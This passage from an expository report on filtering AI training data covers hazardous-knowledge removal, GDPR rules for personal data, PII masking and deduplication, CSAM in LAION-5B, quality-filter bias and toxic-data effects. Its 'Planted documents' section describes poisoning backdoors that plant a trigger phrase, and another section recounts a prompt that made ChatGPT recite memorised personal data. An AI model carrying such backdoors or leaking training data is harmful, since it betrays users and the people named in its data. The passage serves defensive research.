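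Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, support the objection. They put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, then trained models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent, as it always is for users. On WMDP's biology questions, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, which is below the level of guessing because refusals counted as wrong. Its general knowledge score fell only from 80% to 74%. Ordinary refusal training reduced the biology score to 2% but lowered the general knowledge score to 48%.

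Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. This result doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's, because telling a missing subject from a familiar one is easier than separating two kinds of familiar material. Marking might suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers and wants it to help with legitimate virology. It would not protect an open-weight model, which would still contain the knowledge.

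### Limits of small models and a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model is tiny compared with commercial ones. They found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from material a search tool supplies.

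Classifiers also select text by subject, although the aim is to remove text that teaches the skill, and some of that text may never mention the subject. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, reports a trial of selecting tokens by their measured influence instead. The researchers trained a model on biology papers, estimated which tokens had most improved its performance on WMDP's biology questions, and removed them. This reduced its performance 21 times as much as removing random tokens did. The researchers did not compare the method with a subject classifier, so it is unclear whether it would work better than existing filters.

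Medicine is also far more common than weapons information. It accounted for 18% of Rathi and Radford's documents, 1,800 times the share of harmful documents in the worked example. If harmful documents were that common, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 95% instead of 0.9%. A developer filtering weapons text should therefore expect to lose much more harmless text per harmful document removed than the experiments with medicine suggest.

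## Removing personal data and child sexual abuse images

Personal data and child sexual abuse images are harder to filter than medical text, because the law restricts how developers handle the material they have to find. Searching a corpus for names and addresses is itself a regulated use of personal data. A developer can collect as many medical articles as it likes to train a filter, but possessing an abuse image is generally a crime, even for someone who only wants to build a detector.

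### The legal ground for training on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that is public online. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such information. Consent is impractical for scraped data, because a developer cannot ask everyone mentioned on a billion web pages. Developers therefore usually rely on another of these grounds, "legitimate interest".

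The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in December 2024 how this ground applies to AI. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the developer has to pass a test with three steps:

1. Interest. The developer's aim must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
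2. Necessity. The training must serve that aim, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it. Regulators should look closely at how much personal data the developer uses.
3. Balance. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest.

Suppose a company wants to train a general chatbot on a forum for people with diabetes. The company would easily pass the first step. It is doubtful that the posts are necessary, because medical textbooks contain much of the same information without naming patients. The balancing step would be even harder to pass, since the members were writing for one another and would hardly expect a chatbot to learn from their posts. A collection of company press releases, which also name people, would probably pass all three steps.

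People's reasonable expectations matter a great deal to the balance. According to the EDPB, the relevant factors include the website's privacy settings, any relationship between the person and the developer, and whether people know their data is online. Extra safeguards can improve a developer's position, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The best-known court decision on this ground concerns Meta, which announced in April 2025 that it would train AI on public posts by its adult European users. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it started, and the court refused on 23 May 2025.

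The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the court reasoned that Meta had stated its interest precisely and had shown that the alternatives it considered, including synthetic data, would not have worked as well. Meta also removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, and let users object before training began. The court thought users could expect this use of anything they posted after 26 June 2024, when Facebook told them about its plans. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the judges also reasoned that disclosing data that was already public created no additional harm. That is debatable, because a model that has memorised a public post may still repeat it after the person deletes it.

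The court also ruled on special category data, which the GDPR normally forbids companies to use. The GDPR makes an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the court applied it to anything users post about themselves on a public account. The exception does not cover a post that mentions a friend's illness. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) explains that the court relied on a 2014 judgment about search engines for such posts. The court held that the prohibition does not apply to training that targets nobody in particular, and that the friend has to ask for removal.

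Freshfields finds this reasoning compelling, but the comparison with search engines is imperfect because a developer cannot remove a post from a trained model the way Google can remove a link from its results within days of a request.

Other developers should be careful about relying on the ruling, because it came from urgent proceedings, in which courts examine a case less fully. Meta was also able to notify its own users and offer them an objection form, which a company that scrapes other people's websites cannot practically do.

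Later cases have settled little. A court in Schleswig rejected a similar application against Meta in August 2025 for lack of urgency. In Italy, the privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal ground, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports. The Court of Rome has since annulled the fine without deciding whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, notes that the court considered only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. The court held that the regulator had lost its authority over the case once OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises that reasoning and warns that companies could escape enforcement for what they do while launching a product.

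### The proposed changes to the GDPR

EU legislators may settle the question. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an article on AI training to the GDPR, as part of a second Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The member states explicitly opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But by 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), they had agreed on a position that includes a version of it.

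*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new Article 88bis, which would confirm that companies may develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. People would keep their right to object. Companies could not deliberately collect special category data for training. If they found that such data had been included incidentally, they would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

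Another new article covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. If a company bought such data and could not work out who the people were, the data would not count as personal for that company. It would become personal again if the company passed it to someone who could identify the people. The Commission had wanted to change the definition of personal data itself, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused.

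The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation". It reads Article 88bis as an automatic assumption that a company's interest prevails, even over people who have never been its customers, and points out that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway. Cornelißen, by contrast, thinks the balancing step would remain because the legal ground cited in the article includes it. If he is right, the change would mostly confirm what developers already do. Courts would probably have to decide which reading is correct.

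None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, though noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both could be true, since the German objections Rudl describes are mainly about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

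### Finding and masking personal data

Masking makes it easier to pass the necessity and balancing steps. If a model can learn German equally well from a page without its telephone numbers, the developer hardly needs the numbers. A typical procedure is:

1. Search for patterns. Email addresses, telephone numbers and bank card numbers have regular formats that simple software can recognise. Card numbers also end in a check digit calculated from the others, so software can dismiss nine in ten random strings of the same length.
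2. Look for names and addresses with a small language model that labels each word by its role in the sentence. A list of names is not enough, because "Rose" can be a person or a flower.
3. Replace what the software finds. "Call Anna Weber on 030 5550 1234 about the flat at 14 Lindenweg" becomes "Call [NAME] on [PHONE] about the flat at [ADDRESS]". Some developers insert invented details instead, which keeps the sentence natural but may teach the model false facts.
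4. Remove documents that consist mostly of personal details, such as leaked customer lists.

Searching for personal data by pattern takes much less computation than running a language model over trillions of tokens. For Dolma, an open corpus that the Allen Institute for AI first released in 2023, Soldaini and colleagues therefore searched only for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They masked these in documents with five or fewer and removed documents with more.

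Developers rarely mask every name, because a model trained without the names of presidents or novelists would be of little use. Masking only the names of private people is difficult, because software cannot easily tell a public figure from a private person with the same name. Masking names also leaves indirect clues. "The only dentist in the village, who was treated for depression in 2019" identifies the dentist to her neighbours without naming her.

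Even good software misses a lot of personal data in a large corpus. If a corpus has 10 million private telephone numbers and the software finds 98% of them, 200,000 remain. Software also misses personal data in images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) examines part of CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions whose creators had blurred faces automatically. It estimates that the software missed about 102 million faces, and also reports finding passports, bank cards and CVs.

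### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text most readily, so removing duplicates also protects personal details that masking misses. A telephone number that appears once has little effect on a model, but the model can learn to reproduce one that appears on hundreds of copied pages.

When a sequence is repeated in the training data, the rate at which models generate it grows much faster than the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

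Exact copies are easy to find, but most copies on the web differ slightly, for example in their menus or dates. Software can measure how similar two documents are by splitting each into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then dividing the number of distinct runs they share by the number of distinct runs found in either. Checking every pair in a corpus of 10 billion documents would take about 5 × 10^19 comparisons, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash.

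MinHash turns every run of words into a scrambled number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. The software repeats this with, for example, 100 different ways of scrambling, sorts the results into 20 groups of five, and compares two documents only if they agree on an entire group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of that is

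1 − (1 − s^5)^20

which is 99.96% for documents that are 80% similar, 47% at 50% similarity and 5% at 30%. The software therefore catches nearly all close copies and wastes little time on unrelated pages.

Comparing whole documents misses repeated personal data. Somebody's address might appear on 300 pages that otherwise have nothing in common, and MinHash would keep all of them. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues also removed passages of 50 tokens or more that were repeated across documents, but an address is shorter than that.

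### What still leaks

Some personal data gets through both masking and duplicate removal. Researchers have measured how much of it a model reveals, and the results depend heavily on how they prompt the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering normally and recite training text. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. Ordinary users would have seen far less, because this rate came from a deliberate attack, and OpenAI has since addressed the weakness.

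Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Google gave its models the beginnings of training passages and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The models did so less often than earlier Gemma models, and software found no personal information in the passages they had memorised. However, that finding depends on how well the software recognises personal information, and nobody tried to break the models' safeguards.

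The strongest protection is differential privacy, in which the training program limits how much any one sequence of text can change the model and adds random noise to hide the rest of its influence. Google trained a small model called VaultGemma this way in 2025 and detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers only single sequences, so the model can still learn a detail that appears in many of them. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas et al., 2023) reports that about 3% of the personal details could still be extracted from models fine-tuned with a similar guarantee for single sentences.

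### Why erasure is difficult after training

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, for example after a successful objection. A developer can delete a page from its stored corpus once it has found the page. Deleting what the model learned from the page is much harder, because the model doesn't store it as a separate entry. The consumer group in the Cologne case sought an urgent ruling for this reason, saying that data that has flowed into the AI "can only be retrieved with difficulty" (quoted in heise online's *Urgent decision*). Unlearning is still unreliable, and retraining a large model for each request would be far too expensive.

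Erasing one person's data can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) retrained models after removing the personal details that an attacker could extract. The new models had memorised other people's details that the earlier ones had not revealed. A developer that handles requests one at a time should test the whole model again after retraining.

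Companies often block the output instead. A filter can stop a chatbot from printing a particular name, but it will also affect everyone else with that name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. A company also has to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten, whether it wants to filter their names from outputs or leave them out of its next training corpus.

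A developer would avoid the problem if its model contained no personal data in the legal sense. The EDPB accepts that a model can be anonymous if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The GDPR would then not apply to running the model, even if the developer had broken the law while training it. Regulators decide whether a model is anonymous case by case from the developer's documentation, so tests of what data the model leaks can help the developer make its case. If the model retains personal data, another company that deploys it should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

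### When a developer needs sensitive data

A developer may need sensitive data to detect discrimination. Suppose a bank's software rejects far more good borrowers from one ethnic group than from another. This can happen even if the software never received anyone's ethnic origin, because it can pick up the pattern from postcodes or first names. The bank has to know which group applicants belong to in order to notice the difference, so deleting that information would hide the discrimination without ending it.

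Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, therefore permits a narrow use of special category data. Developers of high-risk systems may process it to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary. All these conditions must hold:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the developer limits reuse and protects the data with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms;
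- only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access;
- no other party receives the data;
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The provision replaces one that covered only developers of high-risk systems. It extends the permission to developers of other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them, if the bias could affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. It does not require these additional groups to look for bias.

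The Commission had proposed a looser test than "strictly necessary" for this extension, and the EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, the National Law Review reports. Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording, according to the law firm Cooley.

The deletion rule could be awkward for products that change often. A company that corrects a bias in March and deletes the data may introduce a new bias with an update in June, and would then have to collect the data again and justify doing so. The ban on sharing also makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor. Article 4a permits only work on bias, so a developer cannot rely on it to include medical records in its corpus to make a model better at medicine.

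### The abuse images in LAION-5B

No comparable exception lets developers themselves work with abuse images. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a dataset LAION published in 2022. It contains about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers downloaded the images from the links and trained image generators on them, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Because he could not lawfully browse the images, he used scores that LAION had published with the dataset to pick out links that probably led to sexual content. He sent those links to a service that compares images with known abuse material. Child protection organisations with the legal authority to view such images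 checked part of the results. He identified 3,226 entries as suspected CSAM.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after matching its links and images against lists from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada and from Stanford. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 from Thiel's study. Releasing the new version did not affect the copies of the old dataset that people already had, or the models they had trained on it.

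The 2,236 links were about one in 2.6 million. A random sample of 4,000 items, the size the Chinese standards use, would have had about a 0.15% chance of including any of them.

### How fingerprint matching works

The lists that LAION used contain fingerprints rather than images. A fingerprint is a string of numbers that software calculates from an image and that nobody can turn back into a usable picture. Developers can therefore search for known abuse images without possessing them.

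An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual fingerprints, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, change only slightly when somebody resizes an image or saves it in another format. One simple method, much cruder than PhotoDNA, works like this:

1. Shrink the image to eight rows of eight grey squares.
2. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each that is darker, which gives a string of 64 digits.
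3. Count the positions in which this string differs from each string on the list.
4. Report a match if the number of differences is below a limit.

Choosing the limit is like choosing a classifier's threshold. Suppose the software allows up to five differences. Two random strings would then match with a probability of about 4.5 × 10^-13. Comparing five billion images with a list of three million fingerprints takes 1.5 × 10^16 comparisons, so about 6,800 would match by chance. The number would be higher for real images, which are less varied than random strings. Systems such as PhotoDNA use much longer fingerprints to avoid such false matches.

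Matching detects only images that somebody has already found, checked and put on a list. It misses new photographs and newly generated images, so Thiel's total was a minimum.

### Why developers cannot simply train a detector

A classifier could recognise new child sexual abuse images, but it would have to learn from examples. Possessing such images is a crime under American federal law and in Britain, with narrow exceptions for the police and certain child protection bodies, so a developer that collected them to train a classifier would be breaking the law.

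Developers can instead buy a detector from an organisation that works with lawful holders of the material. Safer by Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) recommends using such purpose-built tools to remove abuse images from training data. Thorn sells one of these tools, so it has a financial interest in the advice, though developers have few alternatives. Buyers also have to trust the seller's recall figures, because they cannot lawfully hold their own test set.

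A developer can also combine two detectors that anybody can train legally, one for adult sexual content and one that estimates the age of people in ordinary photographs. The developer then removes every image that the first detector flags as sexual and the second flags as showing somebody who may be under 18. Age estimates are unreliable for people in their late teens, so a careful developer would set the age limit well above 18 and accept losing some lawful images.

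Testing a finished model raised the same legal problem, because a tester who got it to produce an abuse image would have created illegal material. In November 2025 the British government introduced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill allowing it to authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. The amendment does not give developers a general right to collect abuse images. Under the recitals of the EU's July 2026 regulation, such testing is legitimate only where national law provides a defence, so a company may be able to test in one member state but not in another.

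### Separating images of children from adult content

Removing every abuse image from the training data may not prevent a model from producing new ones, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. For example, they can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen one. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and on lawful adult pornography may therefore be able to produce abuse images. In guidance published in 2024 with the support of several large AI companies, Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human ask developers to keep these two kinds of content apart.

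For a general image model, this usually means removing the adult content, because the model needs ordinary pictures of families and schools. The filter can easily remove too much. Stability AI filtered sexual content very strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022 and found it had also removed many harmless pictures of people. It relaxed the filter for the next version a few weeks later.

### The European ban

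The AI Act's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company that did not intend its system to make such material breaks the ban only if the system does so in a foreseeable and repeatable way, without significant technical modification, and lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently less likely. People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the material.

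For intimate images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. It excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies, and it is not meant to stop companies from developing models that can draw nudity, which have medical and artistic uses. Filtering the training data can do little to prevent the banned images, because a model that can draw both nudity and a particular person's face may be able to combine them. Developers of such models have to rely more on checking prompts and outputs, and on evidence of consent.

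Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch those checks off. The regulation takes a developer's release strategy into account when it comes to correcting misuse, but does not define how much modification is "significant". If deleting a separate safety filter counts as minor, the developer of an open-weight image model will need safeguards in the model itself. Removing sexual content from the training data is one of the few that work without the user's cooperation.

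## Filtering for accuracy and bias without losing diversity

Developers discard text mostly because they think it is poor quality, not because it is private or illegal. Quality filters usually remove far more text than safety filters do, so they largely determine which facts and whose writing a model learns from. But they do not check whether a statement is true, and they can remove one group's writing more often than another's.

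### What quality filters measure

The simplest quality filters apply rules to things that software can count. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes two common ones. One removes any page that contains fewer than two occurrences in total of eight very common English words, including "the", "and" and "with". The other removes any page with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or short runs of words. These rules catch menus, keyword lists and broken files, but they can also remove the lyrics of a song with a long refrain.

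Other filters use a classifier trained on examples of good text. For FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset from the company Hugging Face, the language model Llama 3 graded more than 400,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small classifier learned to imitate the grades, and the developers kept the pages it scored at least 3, which contained about 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

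Both kinds of filter score a text on how it is written. A fluent article claiming that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon would score well, while a correct answer in a misspelt forum post might not. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" would pass easily because it appears in scientific papers.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt one such classifier, the type OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and found that it rated unreliable news sites about as highly as reliable ones. It also gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer, better-educated and more urban parts of the United States.

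A quality filter can even make a model less accurate. Suppose 100 documents answer some question, 90 of them correctly, and the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the documents. If the wrong answer is common in polished articles, a filter might keep 40% of the wrong documents but only 20% of the correct ones. The probability of the correct answer then falls from 90% to

18 / (18 + 4) ≈ 82%

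Mohri and colleagues prove a more general version of this. In their simplified model, a filter improves an answer only if it removes a larger share of the documents with the wrong answer than of those with the right one.

Developers could use a language model to check the claims in each document. At a hundredth of a cent per document, checking the 7.75 billion that the K2 Team scored would cost $775,000, which a large company could afford. But it is hard to know what to check the claims against, since the model may have learned the same errors from the same web pages.

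### Does a large model need a quality filter?

With enough computing power, a developer might do better without any quality filter. Mohri and colleagues tested this on random samples of Common Crawl, because the full collection they used has 240 trillion tokens. They applied five filters to a sample of 670 million tokens:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% |
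| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English language | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times to get the most out of it. They scored each model mainly on how well it predicted text from three collections, all of them cleaned, educational or machine-written.

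When computing power was scarce, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. DCLM-Baseline had only about 14 million tokens left at this scale, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of it. Large enough models still did better on the unfiltered sample.

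Deliberately adding random strings of letters did surprisingly little harm to large models, and adding extra web pages with their words in random order improved them. The researchers attribute the improvement to related words still appearing together, as "France" and "Paris" do in a scrambled sentence about the capital of France. They also suggest that a large model has room to handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

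However, this requires an enormous amount of compute. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before it did better than with RefinedWeb, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. The researchers estimate that the whole collection would beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs and ten times the level in one forecast for 2030. Their estimate also extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. For now, quality filters are still worthwhile for anyone with limited compute.

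The researchers also briefly checked accuracy. They searched Common Crawl for pages about exam questions in four subjects and asked GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, no pages contradicted it. These results are reassuring about textbook facts, but exam questions have settled answers, and false pages may be much more common on rumours, miracle cures and recent events. The researchers expect that a model trained on enough pages calling Copenhagen the capital of France would get the capital wrong.

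The experiment measured how well models predict ordinary text and answer easy questions about science and everyday life. It did not assess safety or legality, so a model that had also learned private addresses or instructions for making weapons would not have scored lower. Pages whose owners have opted out remain off limits in the EU even if they would improve the model.

The English filter removed nearly three quarters of the sample, presumably including much good writing in other languages. Yet large models trained on the unfiltered data became better at predicting English than those trained only on the English part. A developer with enough computing power therefore has less reason to think that dropping other languages helps its English-speaking users.

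### Planted documents

Quality filters are also a weak defence against documents planted to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents such an attack needs. They trained 72 models, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. A developer who did not know the phrase would probably notice nothing in ordinary tests.

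About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were too few. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack that taught a model to comply with harmful requests.

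Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would have made the attack harder as corpora grew. If the number of documents matters instead, a percentage limit on bad content gives almost no protection. Random sampling would also almost certainly miss 250 documents among billions.

A filter's recall is also a percentage, so it can mislead in the same way. A filter that catches 95% of planted documents misses 50 out of 1,000, but 500 out of 10,000. A quality filter might catch gibberish, but it would probably pass planted text in fluent prose, especially on a site that it scores highly. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which developers often use as a model of good writing.

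It is unclear how dangerous such attacks are in practice. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work found harder to implant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a similar hidden behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether any hidden behaviour would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Defenders also have an advantage, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Developers should search the model for hidden behaviour, since no filter is likely to catch every planted document.

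### How a filter creates bias

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, released in 2022, is the best-documented case of a safety filter making a model more biased. Before training, OpenAI filtered out violent and sexual images. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant losing many harmless images, because adding images later is easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

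OpenAI compared two copies of an earlier image generator, one trained on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. For the prompt "a ceo", the first generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men.

OpenAI measured the change by counting words in the image captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased as well. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

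OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and calculated

weight = probability of "full" / probability of "filtered"

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the full dataset gets a weight of 4, so it influences training as much as four copies would. Images similar to those the filter removed get the highest weights.

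Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and the filter removes them at the rates OpenAI found for the two words:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pictures after filtering | 860 | 940 |
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Share after filtering | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Weight (share before / share after) | 1.047 | 0.957 |
| Weighted total | 900 | 900 |

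Reweighting the remaining images restores the dataset's balance but does not replace the images that were filtered out. In OpenAI's dataset, it reduced the changes in the two word counts to about 1%, and the resulting model behaved much more like one trained on unfiltered data.

In the example, the share of women falls by only about two percentage points. A shift that small hardly explains why the generator stopped drawing female executives, so the effect was probably much larger in some kinds of picture than in others. A developer that counted only "woman" and "man" could easily have dismissed the problem.

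Reweighting cannot restore a subject that the filter has removed entirely, such as breastfeeding. If only a few pictures of a subject remain, the model may memorise them when they are given a very high weight, just as it may memorise duplicates. Improving the filter avoids both problems. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, which reduced the bias against women and left more data to train on.

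### Blocklists, dialects and other languages

Word lists had already caused similar damage in text. The creators of C4 removed every page that contained a word on a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that only about 31% of the removed pages were largely sexual. Much of the rest was about subjects such as medicine and law.

The list also removed text by and about minorities. Dodge and colleagues used software that estimates a writer's dialect and found that the list had excluded 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay, lesbian or bisexual people, though many of those pages were neither sexual nor offensive.

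Replacing word lists with classifiers has not solved this. *Data Caricatures* (Deas et al., 2025) examined 12 mostly English training datasets and found that African American Language was underrepresented in all of them, making up just 0.007% of documents in one. Most of the automated filters it tested, including those for language, toxicity and quality, were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. More than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 could also reinforce harmful stereotypes if a model imitated them, so a developer that duplicated existing texts to raise the percentage would repeat those stereotypes too.

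Filters designed for English can fail in other languages. A filter that looks for common English words such as "the" and "with" would reject ordinary Finnish pages. Rules about average word length don't suit languages that build long compound words, and rules that count the spaces between words don't work for Thai, which rarely uses them. FineWeb2, a 2025 dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, therefore sets its filter thresholds separately for each language, using statistics from reference text in that language.

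Filtering too little can be as bad for a small language as filtering too much. Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, asked speakers to check samples from 205 text collections, each labelled as a particular language. At least 15 contained no usable text, often because software had misidentified the language. A developer that counted those collections would overstate the linguistic diversity of its data.

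### Removing toxic text

Developers have long filtered insults and hate speech out of training data, expecting models trained on less abuse to produce less of it. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this filtering can backfire when the developer then tries to make the model polite.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of clean C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts in steps from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering and preference training. Steering finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the model away from that pattern as it generates text. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse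 answers.

The scores below run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic output:

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any correction, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. But with every correction in the table, the model trained on them was less toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. Steering helped most when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data. Above that, toxicity started to rise again.

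Li and colleagues think this is because of how models store rare concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions, so it combines some of them. If toxic text is rare, the model may mix toxicity with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it then disturbs those concepts too. More examples make toxicity easier to separate. They found some support for this in their models' internal representations, which simple classifiers could use to distinguish toxic from harmless text more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan.

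The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to get harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the other, but a difference of that size between samples of 200 could be due to chance.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar effect with harmful content more generally. They graded web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. After safety training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers then trained them a little further on school mathematics, because even harmless extra training can weaken refusals, and measured how often they complied:

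| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

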